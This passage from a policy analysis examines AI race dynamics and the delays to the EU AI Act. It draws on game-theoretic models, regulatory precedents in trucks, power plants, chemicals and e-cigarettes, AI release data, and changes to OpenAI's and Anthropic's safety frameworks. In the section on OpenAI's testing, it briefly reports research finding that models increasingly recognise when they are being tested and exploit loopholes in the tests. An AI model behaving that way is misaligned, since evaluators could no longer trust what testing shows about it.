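Some models make racing inevitable by assumption. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses alone becomes less secure almost by definition, because the formula has no term for a disaster.

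*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose either to race towards superintelligence, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or to pause. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe gives each state a loss of *C*, which can be greater than 1.

An invented case along these lines shows how the answer depends on *C*. Suppose the states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing, and a state that races against a pausing rival wins three times in four. If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 0.5 and racing is worth 0.75 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), so pausing is better once *C* passes about 1.2. If the rival races, pausing is better only when *C* is above about 4.7. Both states therefore race when *C* is below 1.2 and pause when it is above 4.7. Between those values, each does whatever it expects the other to do.

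Roussel and colleagues call that middle range a trust game. They also find an asymmetric outcome in which a cautious leader pauses and a weaker rival races, hoping to overtake it. Uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible makes pausing more attractive, since neither side can count on racing to succeed.

What matters is the cost that governments perceive. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters and opinion polls as signs that it is rising, but they concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited. Polls of the public are also weak evidence of how a government would value a catastrophe against military supremacy. (Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe.)

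### Does regulating first hand over the lead?

Opponents of early rules argue that a country that regulates first loses to one that does not. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, said a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". In the law article *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) identifies three assumptions behind this argument and rejects all of them.

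It assumes that a lead lasts. Abiri answers that AI capabilities spread too quickly, and cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. That is a fair reason to doubt that moving a few months faster gives a lasting advantage. But a percentage gap in performance does not measure time, and a short lead might be enough if a country could use it decisively. Fast copying also helps a leader that pauses, up to a point, because the leader stops producing things to copy. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up.

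The argument also assumes that removing rules makes development much faster. Abiri replies that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty. Much of the research on this concerns environmental regulation, and one review Abiri cites found that its effects on competitiveness were generally small. This research may not apply to a rule whose whole purpose is to slow frontier development, though it applies better to rules like the EU's requirements for hiring tools, which have little to do with who builds the most powerful model.

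The third assumption is that the extra speed makes the country safer overall. Abiri argues that it does the opposite, by making information warfare easier, then spreading the ability to make biological weapons, and eventually producing systems nobody can control. Whether these harms outweigh the benefit of being ahead depends on how likely and how bad they are, and the results of the race models depend on the same two factors. Abiri calls all three assumptions false, but the evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that nobody should take them for granted.

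Armstrong and colleagues did not consider a rule that binds only one team, but the assumptions of their two-team race, described earlier, are enough to work out its effect. Suppose a law requires full safety of one team and leaves the other unregulated. The unregulated team can now win while giving up less safety, so its best level of safety rises from 0.5 to about 0.82. It wins two races in three, and in that sense the law does give it the lead. But the risk of disaster falls from 50 to 12 per cent, and the regulated team's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33, because every race it wins now ends safely.

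That depends on how much skill matters. With µ = 0.2 instead of 1, the regulated team wins less than 3 per cent of the time and is worse off than it would be without regulation. The objection to regulating first is therefore strongest where cutting corners brings a large advantage.

The design of the rule matters as well. In Gan's model of two countries, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both race. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, the chance falls to 29 per cent, almost as low as the 27 per cent from a pause by both. But a monthly limit on risk that binds only the leader raises it to 97 per cent. The limit slows the leader late in the race, when systems are most dangerous, and gives the follower time to draw level. (All these figures assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes.)

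### Whose delay it is

The argument about losing the lead does not apply to a delay that all competitors share. In Gan's model of a contest between labs, each lab's odds of winning depend only on the differences between the labs' finishing dates, so the odds would not change if every lab finished a month earlier. Postponing a common rule therefore gives no lab an advantage, and all of them run extra risk in the meantime.

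The EU's postponement is mostly of this kind. The AI Act covers companies that sell high-risk systems in the Union wherever they are based, so American, Chinese and European vendors of hiring tools all got the same sixteen-month delay. A rule on development itself may cover only some competitors. The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill, for example, would bind developers within reach of American law but not their foreign rivals. Delaying such a rule spares the developers it would bind a possible handicap, so the three assumptions matter in that case.

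None of these models includes an exemption for systems released before a cut-off date, so they leave out the extra incentive to release early that such a date may create.

### From equilibrium to behaviour

These models show what players would do if they had given aims and calculated well. They do not test how companies and governments actually behave, and both may have other aims or calculate less well.

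A few researchers have had people play simple versions of the race. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes one such game, in which two companies choose each round between a safe step, which moves them forward by 1, and an unsafe step, which moves them forward by 1.5. After the fifth round, the race has a one-in-five chance of ending each round. The leader takes a prize, but a company that has taken unsafe steps may lose everything it has earned. The paper compared language models with people in this game and found that the models' strategies were more extreme.

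For a wide range of risks, theory alone cannot predict whether companies in a race like this will play safe. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) compares a company that always plays safe with one that never does. If never playing safe carries less than about a 52 per cent chance of losing everything, the only equilibrium is for both to be unsafe. Above about 92 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both to be safe. Between those figures, either can happen. The experiment's main finding was that players took more unsafe steps when they were behind. The game leaves out the shared disaster at the centre of the AI models, because a company that fails ruins only itself.

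## Measured effects of late rules and exemptions in other industries

Economists have measured a rush to beat a cut-off date in the American heavy-truck market. Others have studied the later effects of exempting old products that their owners keep using for decades.

### Trucks bought ahead of the 2007 engine standards

In 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cut the exhaust limits for heavy diesel engines by 90 per cent for soot and slightly more for nitrogen oxides, starting with the 2007 model year. Trucks sold earlier were exempt. The EPA expected the new equipment to add $3,230 to the price of a truck, while industry analysts predicted $7,000 to $10,000. Haulage firms had six years' notice, and the expected price rise gave them a good reason to buy early.

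Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2018), in *Anticipation and environmental regulation*, estimate that firms bought 31,164 extra trucks before the standard took effect and that sales then fell by about as much. They put the environmental damage over those trucks' lifetimes at up to $118 million, or roughly $3,800 a truck.

In the working paper behind the article, Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2017) predicted monthly sales of the heaviest class of truck from 1991 to 2015, using economic output, oil prices, the year and the season, and compared actual sales with the prediction. In the seven months before the standard, sales were about 4,450 a month higher than predicted, against a long-run average of about 14,400. In the seven months after it, they were about 5,200 a month lower than predicted.

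Firms mostly bought trucks earlier and did not buy more overall. The rush may even have done some good, because a sudden supply of new trucks lowers freight rates and pushes the oldest and dirtiest trucks into early retirement.

The size of the rush is much less certain than the published figure suggests. The working paper's estimates imply about 11,000 extra trucks if the window is five months instead of seven, and about 44,000 if it is six. Oil prices rose by 66 per cent in 2007, and their effect is hard to separate from that of the standard. Canada adopted the same limits at the same time and Mexico followed a year later, so there was no suitable comparison group.

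The working paper dates the start of the standard to July 2007, but FleetOwner's *To pre-buy or not* (2005) gives January. In March 2007, Smith and Lockridge reported in *2007 Truck Market* that buyers had shifted purchases from 2007 to 2006 and that dealers had stocked up on trucks with the old engines. If January is right, most of the seven months counted as "before" the standard were after it, and some of the extra sales may have been dealers clearing that stock. The method also fits a separate average to each year, so a strong first half of 2007 will tend to make the second half look weak, whatever the cause. The rush almost certainly happened, and industry analysts at the time estimated it at about 55,000 trucks, but nobody has measured it precisely.

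Other deadlines had weaker or disputed effects. Lam and Bausell (2007) found that truck production rose by 20 to 23 per cent in the six months before an earlier engine deadline, but Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins found no effect as strong on sales in 1998, 2002 or 2010. They suggest that the 2007 engines were unusual because they were expensive and used unfamiliar technology.

The consultancy ERM (2022) found no sign that employment in truck manufacturing rose and fell around four engine rules, including the 2007 rule. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Environmental Group Says 'No Evidence' of Truck Prebuys* (2022) reports that Kenny Vieth of ACT Research, which follows the truck market, called ERM's conclusion nonsense. The employment result could be correct even if buyers rushed to get trucks before the rules took effect, because a factory can build more trucks for a few months by paying overtime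 instead of hiring.

### Utilities that prepared early

Notice of a rule can also make companies prepare for it. Clay, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Impacts of the Clean Air Act on the Power Sector from 1938-1994*, studied nearly every fossil-fuel power plant in the United States over those years. The first Clean Air Act, in 1963, gave the federal government authority over air pollution, but officials hardly used it. A much stronger act in 1970 put pressure on plants in polluted counties to clean up.

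That pressure lowered the productivity of plants in the affected counties by about 16 per cent, but the loss was concentrated in plants built before 1963. Utilities had designed later plants with regulation in mind, fitting dust filters and leaving room for equipment that did not yet exist. They also became less likely to build in counties with pollution monitors.

The contrast with the trucks makes sense because a truck bought in 2006 would never have to meet the 2007 limits, while a power plant built in 1965 might have to meet later ones. Two cases cannot establish a general rule, but they suggest that the treatment of existing products affects what companies do during a delay. Exempting those products encourages companies to sell before the rule takes effect, while applying the rule to everyone gives them a reason to build something that can comply.

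### Power plants that outlived their exemption's purpose

The 1970 act set federal emission limits for new power plants only. In 1977 Congress added New Source Review, a permit programme that in effect required new coal boilers to have scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from exhaust gases. A scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost $25 million to $150 million. Existing boilers were exempt unless their owners made a "major modification".

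*Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) found that over 40 per cent of the coal boilers running in 1977 were still running in 2018. Lawmakers had assumed that the old boilers would close after about 30 years.

Some of the boilers might have lasted that long anyway. To isolate the effect of the exemption, the study compared exempt boilers with regulated ones, allowing for their characteristics and for other pollution rules, including state rules that earlier researchers had left out. It also used the fact that the programme treated boilers differently according to size and purpose. In the published version, Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues (2025) conclude that the exemption made a boiler 60 per cent less likely to retire in a given year and kept it running for about 1,150 more hours annually.

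The exemption reduces the boilers' yearly retirement rate by 2.4 percentage points, which implies a rate of about 1.6 per cent with the exemption and 4 per cent without it. If those rates held for 30 years, 62 per cent of exempt boilers would still be running, compared with 29 per cent if the same boilers had no exemption.

The published study estimates the damage from the extra sulphur dioxide at up to $2.5 billion a year. The 2022 draft put it at up to $65 billion for 1998 alone. Both versions find that the exemption kept the boilers in service longer, but the damage estimate changed so much between them that it deserves little weight.

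Evidence from other countries is similar. *Vintage differentiated regulations and plant survival*, by Coysh, Johnstone and colleagues, examined coal plants in 31 countries between 1962 and 2012. According to Bialek and colleagues' summary, plants retired significantly later where the rules for old and new plants differed more.

An exemption does not necessarily raise total pollution by keeping old plants open. Heutel (2010), in *Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy*, modelled owners' decisions using data on about 1,800 boilers a year, 87 per cent of them exempt in 1985. In a simulation that ended the exemption that year, emissions were 60 per cent lower by 1995. But when Heutel kept the exemption and relaxed the standard for new boilers, emissions rose even though owners invested in more new boilers, because many of these burned coal. Weakening the rule for new plants,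 so that owners have less reason to keep old ones, is therefore not a reliable way to reduce pollution.

### The cost of a modification trigger

The limit on major modifications was supposed to stop owners from rebuilding old plants piece by piece, but regulators rarely enforced it for twenty years. In 1999 the Justice Department sued seven utility companies and the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority, claiming that work the defendants had called routine maintenance was major modification.

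Bushnell and Wolfram (2012), in *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations*, studied how owners responded to the stricter enforcement. They used plants that already had scrubbers as a baseline for investment without the threat of New Source Review, because those plants had little to lose from it (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2006, an earlier draft). Plants without scrubbers cut their capital spending by more than plants with them. The published article found no discernible effect on other inputs or on emissions, so owners seem to have postponed improvements without making the plants noticeably dirtier.

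Detroit Edison ran into this problem in 2000, when it wanted to replace failing turbine blades with a newer design that would use less fuel and break down less often. An EPA official ruled that this was a major modification, and the company eventually agreed to limit the plant's output to its previous level. A vendor that wants to repair a biased but exempt hiring tool could face a similar choice under the AI Act.

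According to *The Effectiveness of Litigation as a Policy Instrument* (2019), the enforcement campaign eventually led to legal settlements covering a third of the country's coal-fired plants. The settlements caused large cuts in emissions and lowered local death rates from heart and lung disease. Electricity customers probably paid much of the cost. Although the plants had run for decades without modern controls, they could still be fitted with scrubbers.

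### Two laws for chemicals already in use

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976. When the EPA began reviewing chemicals under it in 1979, about 62,000 were already in commerce, and companies could keep selling them without doing anything. The EPA could order a company to test one of them only after showing that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that people or the environment were exposed to a lot of it.

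GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by the auditors who work for Congress, found that the EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 in 26 years. A voluntary programme did better, with companies agreeing to provide data on about 2,800 high-volume chemicals. (The law did not require tests for new chemicals either, so the EPA mostly had to predict their toxicity from similar molecules.)

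The EPA had even more trouble restricting chemicals, and by 2009 it had restricted only five existing ones since 1976, according to GAO. A federal appeals court threw out the EPA's 1989 rule against most uses of asbestos two years later for lack of "substantial evidence". GAO's 2013 testimony *Chemical Regulation* said the EPA had ordered tests on another 34 chemicals since 2009 and had chosen 83 for risk assessment. At the EPA's pace at the time, those assessments would take at least ten years.

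A 2016 reform required the EPA to evaluate existing chemicals on a schedule and made it easier for the agency to order tests. The EPA finally banned chrysotile asbestos, the only form still imported, in 2024.

The European Union took a different approach in REACH, its 2007 chemicals regulation. Food Packaging Forum's *REACH* describes its principle as "no data, no market", under which a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it with safety information or stop selling it. According to ChemistryViews' *21,551 Chemicals Registered on EU Market*, companies had until 2010 to register substances they handled in amounts above 1,000 tonnes a year, until 2013 for those above 100 tonnes, and until May 2018 for the rest. A company could use these later dates only if it had told the regulator in advance which existing substances it sold, so the delay at least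 gave the regulator a list of those substances.

| | US law, 1976 to 2016 | REACH, from 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to act first | The EPA | The company |
| Information on existing chemicals | Tests required for fewer than 200 by 2005, and another 34 from 2009 to 2013 | 21,551 substances registered by mid-2018 |
| Restrictions | Five chemicals or classes of chemicals | About 70 entries, many inherited from older laws; 59 further listings require authorisation |

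Companies registered fewer substances than the 30,000 the EU had forecast, according to ICIS's *Fewer chemicals registered than expected in EU as Reach passes final milestone* (2018). Some companies may have dropped products to avoid the cost, but the forecast could also have been too high. Braunschweiler, a scientist at the European Chemicals Agency, noted that the final number was similar to the number on the US market.

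Companies can also register chemicals using weak data. The agency originally had to check only 5 per cent of the files in each tonnage band, a share that the European Commission raised to 20 per cent in 2020. A chemical's registration status does not establish whether it is safe. The comparison is strong evidence that deadlines and a duty on companies produce more information, but much weaker evidence about how many people avoided harm.

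### The e-cigarette delay

In May 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a rule bringing e-cigarettes under federal tobacco law. From 8 August 2016, new products needed authorisation before going on sale. Products already on sale that day could stay on the market for two years while their makers applied for authorisation, and then for up to another year while the FDA reviewed the application.

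In the summer of 2017, the FDA postponed the application deadline from August 2018 to August 2022 and removed the one-year limit on sales during review. It did so because it had not finished its guidance on what an application should contain, and because its commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, hoped that e-cigarettes would help adult smokers give up cigarettes. Trials have since found that e-cigarettes do help some smokers quit.

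Teenagers' use of e-cigarettes then rose sharply. Much of the growth came from Juul, which went on sale in 2015, early enough to benefit from the FDA's grace period. Juul's US retail sales increased about sevenfold between 2016 and 2017. The government's National Youth Tobacco Survey asks students each year whether they have used an e-cigarette in the past 30 days.

| Survey year | High-school students using e-cigarettes | Status of a product like Juul under the original 2016 timetable |
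|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 11.7% | On sale; application not yet due |
| 2018 | 20.8% | On sale; application not yet due |
| 2019 | 27.5% | On sale during FDA review, if its maker had applied |
| 2020 | 19.6% | Off sale, unless the FDA had authorised it or allowed more time |

The dates do not fit well with the common claim that the postponement caused this surge. The 2018 survey ended before the original deadline in August 2018, and the 2019 survey ended before the extra year of sales would have run out. If Juul's maker had applied on time, the device would probably have been on sale throughout the rise even without the postponement. The original rule's grace period matters more, because it let every product on sale in August 2016 stay on the market for at least two years.

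The postponement may still have made the problem worse. Companies that would never have applied could keep selling after August 2018, and those that would have applied had less reason to collect evidence on teenage use or to market their products carefully. This effect is hard to measure because the delay applied to the whole country at once.

The FDA could still act in the meantime. In September 2018 it told five large manufacturers to produce plans for reducing youth use and warned that it might bring the deadline forward. Juul stopped selling most of its flavours in shops that November.

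In March 2018, health groups led by the American Academy of Pediatrics sued over the postponement. A federal judge in Maryland struck it down in May 2019, holding that the FDA could not suspend a review that Congress had required. The judge later gave companies ten months to apply and allowed products with pending applications to remain on sale for up to a year. Because of the pandemic, the deadline was then moved to 9 September 2020. The delay was therefore 25 months instead of the four years the FDA had planned.

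Teenage use had already fallen by the 2020 survey, which ended before that deadline, so the review cannot explain the fall. Other changes by then included the withdrawal of more flavours, an outbreak of lung injuries linked to vaping (mostly of cannabis products) and a new national minimum age of 21 for buying tobacco.

The FDA received applications for more than six million products and rejected most of them. It first authorised an e-cigarette in October 2021. In June 2022 it ordered Juul off the market, but a court blocked the order the next day and the FDA soon suspended it. In July 2025 the agency authorised Juul's device with tobacco and menthol flavours. By then Juul had been on sale for ten years, and no final decision had removed it from the market.

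Elf Bar, a disposable e-cigarette that arrived after 2016 without authorisation, had no grace period and was illegal to sell, but teenage users named it most often of any brand in the 2023 survey. An earlier date for product review would not have fixed that, because the FDA was already failing to keep illegal products out of shops.

### How far these results apply to AI

The truck results may understate how much AI escapes a rule through early sales. Factories could build only so many trucks before the deadline, and each truck bought early replaced a later purchase. Under the AI Act, one early sale is enough to exempt later sales of the same version, so a vendor has no reason to build up stock, and sales need not fall after the deadline. Researchers looking for a rush in AI would have to count product launches just before the deadline, because the number of copies sold might not change.

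An exempt AI tool could also compete with compliant ones for as long as its vendor keeps the design unchanged, whereas truck makers could not keep building the old engines. If compliance is expensive, the exempt tool has a cost advantage over newer rivals, much as old boilers did over new ones.

The figures on boiler survival are harder to apply to AI. A boiler lasts for decades and is expensive to replace, while many AI vendors revise their software every few weeks and replace the underlying model every year or two. This turnover could end most exemptions before they do much damage, unless vendors slow it down to stay exempt. The cut in spending at vulnerable power plants is better evidence about AI than boiler survival, because it reflects owners' reluctance to make improvements, which has little to do with how long the equipment lasts.

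Refitting a hosted AI tool costs much less than refitting a fleet of boilers, each of which needed its own scrubber, so cost is a weaker reason to exempt the tool from later rules.

The lesson from the chemical laws probably applies best to AI, because it concerns who must produce information and what happens if they do not. An AI regulator that must find evidence of harm before it can demand test results would be in much the same position as the EPA in 1979. The AI Act's August 2027 deadline for older general-purpose models is closer to REACH. Exempt high-risk systems have no equivalent of the EU's advance list of existing chemicals, and regulators may not know which tools are exempt. Requiring vendors to declare these tools would cost little and would not force anyone to redesign a product.

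REACH also dealt with the highest-volume chemicals first. Lawmakers could similarly set the earliest compliance deadlines for the old AI systems that affect the most people. They would need to measure use rather than the number of copies, since one hosted tool may screen more applicants than a thousand installed ones.

E-cigarettes are the closest match for AI in how fast they spread. Juul grew from a minor brand to hold most of the market in about two years, less time than the original rule gave its maker to apply and wait for an answer. A timetable that seems reasonable when regulators write it can be too slow for a product that spreads that fast. The FDA's 2018 warning to manufacturers suggests that a regulator should keep some power to act early, even while the main duties are on hold.

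All of these comparisons are too optimistic for open-weight models, because the models can be copied freely. Factories have to keep making chemicals, and a Juul user needs new pods every few days, so a ban on sales soon reduces use. People who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it without further supplies.

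## What AI companies did while rules were pending

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but the European Commission could not fine the provider of a general-purpose model until 2 August 2026. In those two years, companies released 138 models that Epoch AI, a research group, has scored on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Thirteen of them set a new record, and the top score rose from 130 to about 162.

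Companies released 62 of the 138 models before the 2 August 2025 cut-off for older models, and so have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance. The other 76 had no extra time.

The total is only a rough guide because Epoch AI counts each size of a model separately. For example, it counts six versions of one Chinese coding model, all from the same day in September 2024, as six models. A different list, of "notable" models, shows a fall from 119 in 2023 to 98 in 2024 and 95 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A model is notable if it meets a test such as advancing the state of the art or having over a million monthly users, according to Epoch AI's *AI Models*. Staff at Epoch AI choose these models partly by hand, so the fall could reflect their choices. Neither list counts the products that other companies build on the models.

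Most of these releases would have happened whether or not a rule applied. Companies released slightly more scored models in the year after the EU's duties began than in the year before, and the duties do not limit how often a company may release models. Two years of data from a growing field cannot prove that the duties had no effect on the pace of releases. But delaying such a rule probably changes the conditions under which companies release models more than it changes how many they release.

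The extra time for older models also matters less as newer ones overtake them. The highest-scoring model from before the August 2025 cut-off was OpenAI's o3-pro, at 147.5. By August 2026, 47 of the 76 later models had scored higher, including a small one, GPT-5.4 Mini.

The interim created by the postponement of the high-risk rules began only in August 2026. If Epoch AI keeps scoring models at the previous year's rate, it will score about 100 more by December 2027. The record score has recently risen by 14 points a year, and at that rate it would rise about 19 points over the sixteen months. That is almost as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and GPT-5, from August 2025. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore run on a far more capable model than one first sold in August 2026, and both would be exempt.

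### Sixteen months of falling prices

AI is also getting cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. The cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Over sixteen months that gives

13^(16/12) ≈ 31

So if analysing a batch of CVs to a given standard cost €31 in August 2026, it would cost about €1 in December 2027, assuming that the trend holds and that reading CVs follows the same trend as the benchmarks. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) measures the decline only from 2023, so the trend has a short history.

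Other estimates vary considerably. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports a slower decline and cites work by Erol and colleagues in which the rate depends heavily on the benchmark.

| Estimate | Fall in cost per year | Fall over sixteen months |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, overall | 13-fold | 31-fold |
| Roodman and Bye, games | 7- to 10-fold | 13- to 22-fold |
| Roodman and Bye, mathematics | 16- to 19-fold | 40- to 51-fold |
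| *The Price of Progress* | 5- to 10-fold | 9- to 22-fold |
| Erol and colleagues, AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 3.2-fold | 5-fold |
| Erol and colleagues, MATH 500 (easier mathematics) | 24.5-fold | 71-fold |

Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given score falls 75-fold a year when models first reach it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. If a hiring tool needs only what models could already do in 2024, the sixteen-month fall in cost may be nearer 8-fold than 31-fold.

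A 31-fold fall in cost is likely to let small firms enter the market, and to lead employers who used to screen only some applications by machine to screen all of them. It does not mean 31 times as many hiring tools, let alone 31 times the harm, because vendors still have to find customers and connect their software to those customers' systems, and cheaper screening does not increase the number of job applicants.

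Falling prices could also make the exemption less valuable over time. A vendor that keeps its design unchanged to stay exempt may have to keep its old model too, while a newer rival gets the same performance for a fraction of the price. Suppose the old model costs 50 cents per applicant. A rival that starts sixteen months later might pay less than 2 cents, saving about €480,000 on a million applicants. That could easily exceed the cost of complying. But if the old model costs half a cent per applicant, the saving is under €5,000 and the vendor has little reason to give up its exemption.

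### Is there a race to the market?

Sergey Lagodinsky, the Green member of the European Parliament who called the exemption a loophole, expects the incentive to sell early to be strongest for the riskiest systems, because they have the most obligations. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory told Soares that some companies might push risky systems onto the market before late 2027 to avoid the cost of complying. Both made these predictions in the spring of 2026, before lawmakers adopted the delay. No study can have measured the full effect yet, because the cut-off for hiring tools is still a year away.

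The August 2025 cut-off for general-purpose models is the closest thing to a test of whether companies rush releases to avoid new rules, since a company that released a model just before it gained two years to comply. Epoch AI's release dates show no such rush. Companies released ten scored models in April 2025, six in May, five in June and four in July, then six just after the cut-off. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI released two open-weight models on 5 August, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in three sizes on 7 August. If OpenAI had badly wanted the extra two years, it would presumably have tried to launch GPT-5 a week earlier.

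Monthly counts jump around too much to detect a small rush. Companies released twelve scored models in July 2026, just before the Commission could start issuing fines, which looks suspicious until one sees that they had released thirteen in April. Releasing a model in July rather than August did not spare its provider any of the duties for general-purpose models. (It did give the maker of a chatbot four more months to start marking its output as artificial.)

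The 2025 result is weak evidence about hiring tools. The dates are for each model's first release anywhere, which may not be when it reached the EU. The incentive to release early was also modest, because the extra time ran out after two years and large AI companies could afford the paperwork. Claude Opus 4.1 might not have needed an earlier release to get the later deadline, because the Commission would treat it as the same model as Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, if Anthropic built both on the same pre-training run. A small vendor of hiring tools has more to gain from releasing early, since its exemption has no end date and the cost of complying is large relative to its sales.

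Some companies have instead kept products out of the EU. In July 2024, Meta announced that it would not release its multimodal Llama models (which handle images as well as text) there, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main complaint was about data-protection law, so the AI Act's timetable probably had little to do with the decision. But the case shows why it is hard to test whether companies are rushing to release products before the cut-off. If the postponement persuades a company to launch a useful product that it would otherwise have withheld from Europe, the launch will look the same as an attempt to beat the cut-off.

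European banks, which use high-risk AI systems to assess credit, welcomed the delay, according to *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026). Their reaction does not show how they will use the time, since a bank might be pleased because it can now prepare properly or because it can buy an exempt system in the meantime.

A proper test would compare first-sale dates for software on the high-risk list with those for similar business software not on it, inside and outside the EU. It should cover the months around December 2027 and the first half of 2026, when the law still set the cut-off at August 2026 and nervous vendors might have hurried to meet it. But the Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, so many vendors may have guessed that they didn't need to hurry.

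### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

Several AI companies have published policies on catastrophic risks. These policies show competitive pressure more directly, because companies sometimes use them to explain what they will do if a rival is less careful.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches "High" capability if, for example, it could give someone with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. "Critical" capabilities also require safeguards during development, and OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified those safeguards.

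In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception that lets it adjust its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets four conditions for doing so. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

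The exception is defensible because, if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm than before but still inconvenience scientists with legitimate questions. However, two companies with the same clause could lower their standards in turn. Each would only have to keep its standards slightly above the other's latest ones, and each step might add little risk by itself. OpenAI's third condition should prevent this if the company judges the total risk honestly, but OpenAI makes that judgement itself.

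The clause permits OpenAI to lower its safeguards, but does not show that it has done so. There is more concrete evidence about testing. Four days before OpenAI published the new framework, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had given some testers less than a week to examine a forthcoming model, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI said automated tests had made the work more efficient. In the framework, it adds that it can now improve models more often, with less new training, and so needs tests that can keep up, backed by occasional deeper examinations.

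Faster tests are not necessarily worse. A model that differs only slightly from its predecessor does not need six months of new study, and a computer can run thousands of questions overnight. But Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. Examiners need time to notice this, so they are more likely to miss it when testing is shortened.

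### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic published its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the policy's central commitment as a promise to pause the development and deployment of models if Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place before they reached the next level of capability. The company dropped this promise on 24 February 2026.

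Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic hopes to promote the industry-wide measures but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic admits that this situation had not yet arisen.

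That admission means Anthropic gave up the promise before it had ever forced the company to pause. The promise was most useful in exactly the situation for which Anthropic withdrew it, though one could call the withdrawal honest, since a company that expects to break a promise should say so in advance. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises by any AI company worthless.

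In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation as its reasons. An executive asked what sense there was in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

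Anthropic kept some restraint by committing to follow the stricter industry-wide measures if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This resembles the middle range in the race models, where each firm is willing to go slowly if it expects the others to. A company in that situation needs a reliable way of knowing what its rivals are doing, which a policy document cannot provide.

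The new policy also covers models already in use better than the old policy and some laws do. Anthropic promises to publish a risk report every three to six months covering all its publicly deployed models, whereas California's SB 53 requires transparency reports only at release. Outside experts are to review some of Anthropic's reports. The public would at least learn from the reports if an old model turned out to be more dangerous than Anthropic had thought, though Anthropic no longer promises to stop if that happens.

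It is hard to say how long any of this will last. Anthropic lists three further versions of the policy between April and May 2026, making four in about three months. Companies should be able to correct their mistakes as they learn, but a regulator that relies on a voluntary policy during a delay cannot assume the policy will be the same when the delay ends.

### Safeguards that came before the duty

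Companies also took many safety measures that no law yet required. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. That year, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

Anthropic first applied what it calls ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, about ten weeks before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began. They include classifiers (separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs), payments to outsiders who find ways around them, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic kept these protections when it dropped its promise to pause, and its 2026 policy commits it to maintaining or improving them.

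Most leading Western developers also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in the summer of 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signing helped a company show that it was meeting duties that would soon apply anyway, and brought some leniency in the first year. The signatures are therefore better evidence that companies respond to a coming law than that they would behave well without one.

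The same could be true of the earlier safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI knew in May 2025 that the EU's duties were about to start, much as American utilities in the 1960s could see stricter pollution laws coming. If companies adopted voluntary safeguards partly because they expected rules, those safeguards don't prove that rules are unnecessary, though supporters of waiting sometimes cite them as proof. No one can observe what the companies would have done with no law in prospect, and public fear of a disaster would have given them some reason to be careful anyway.

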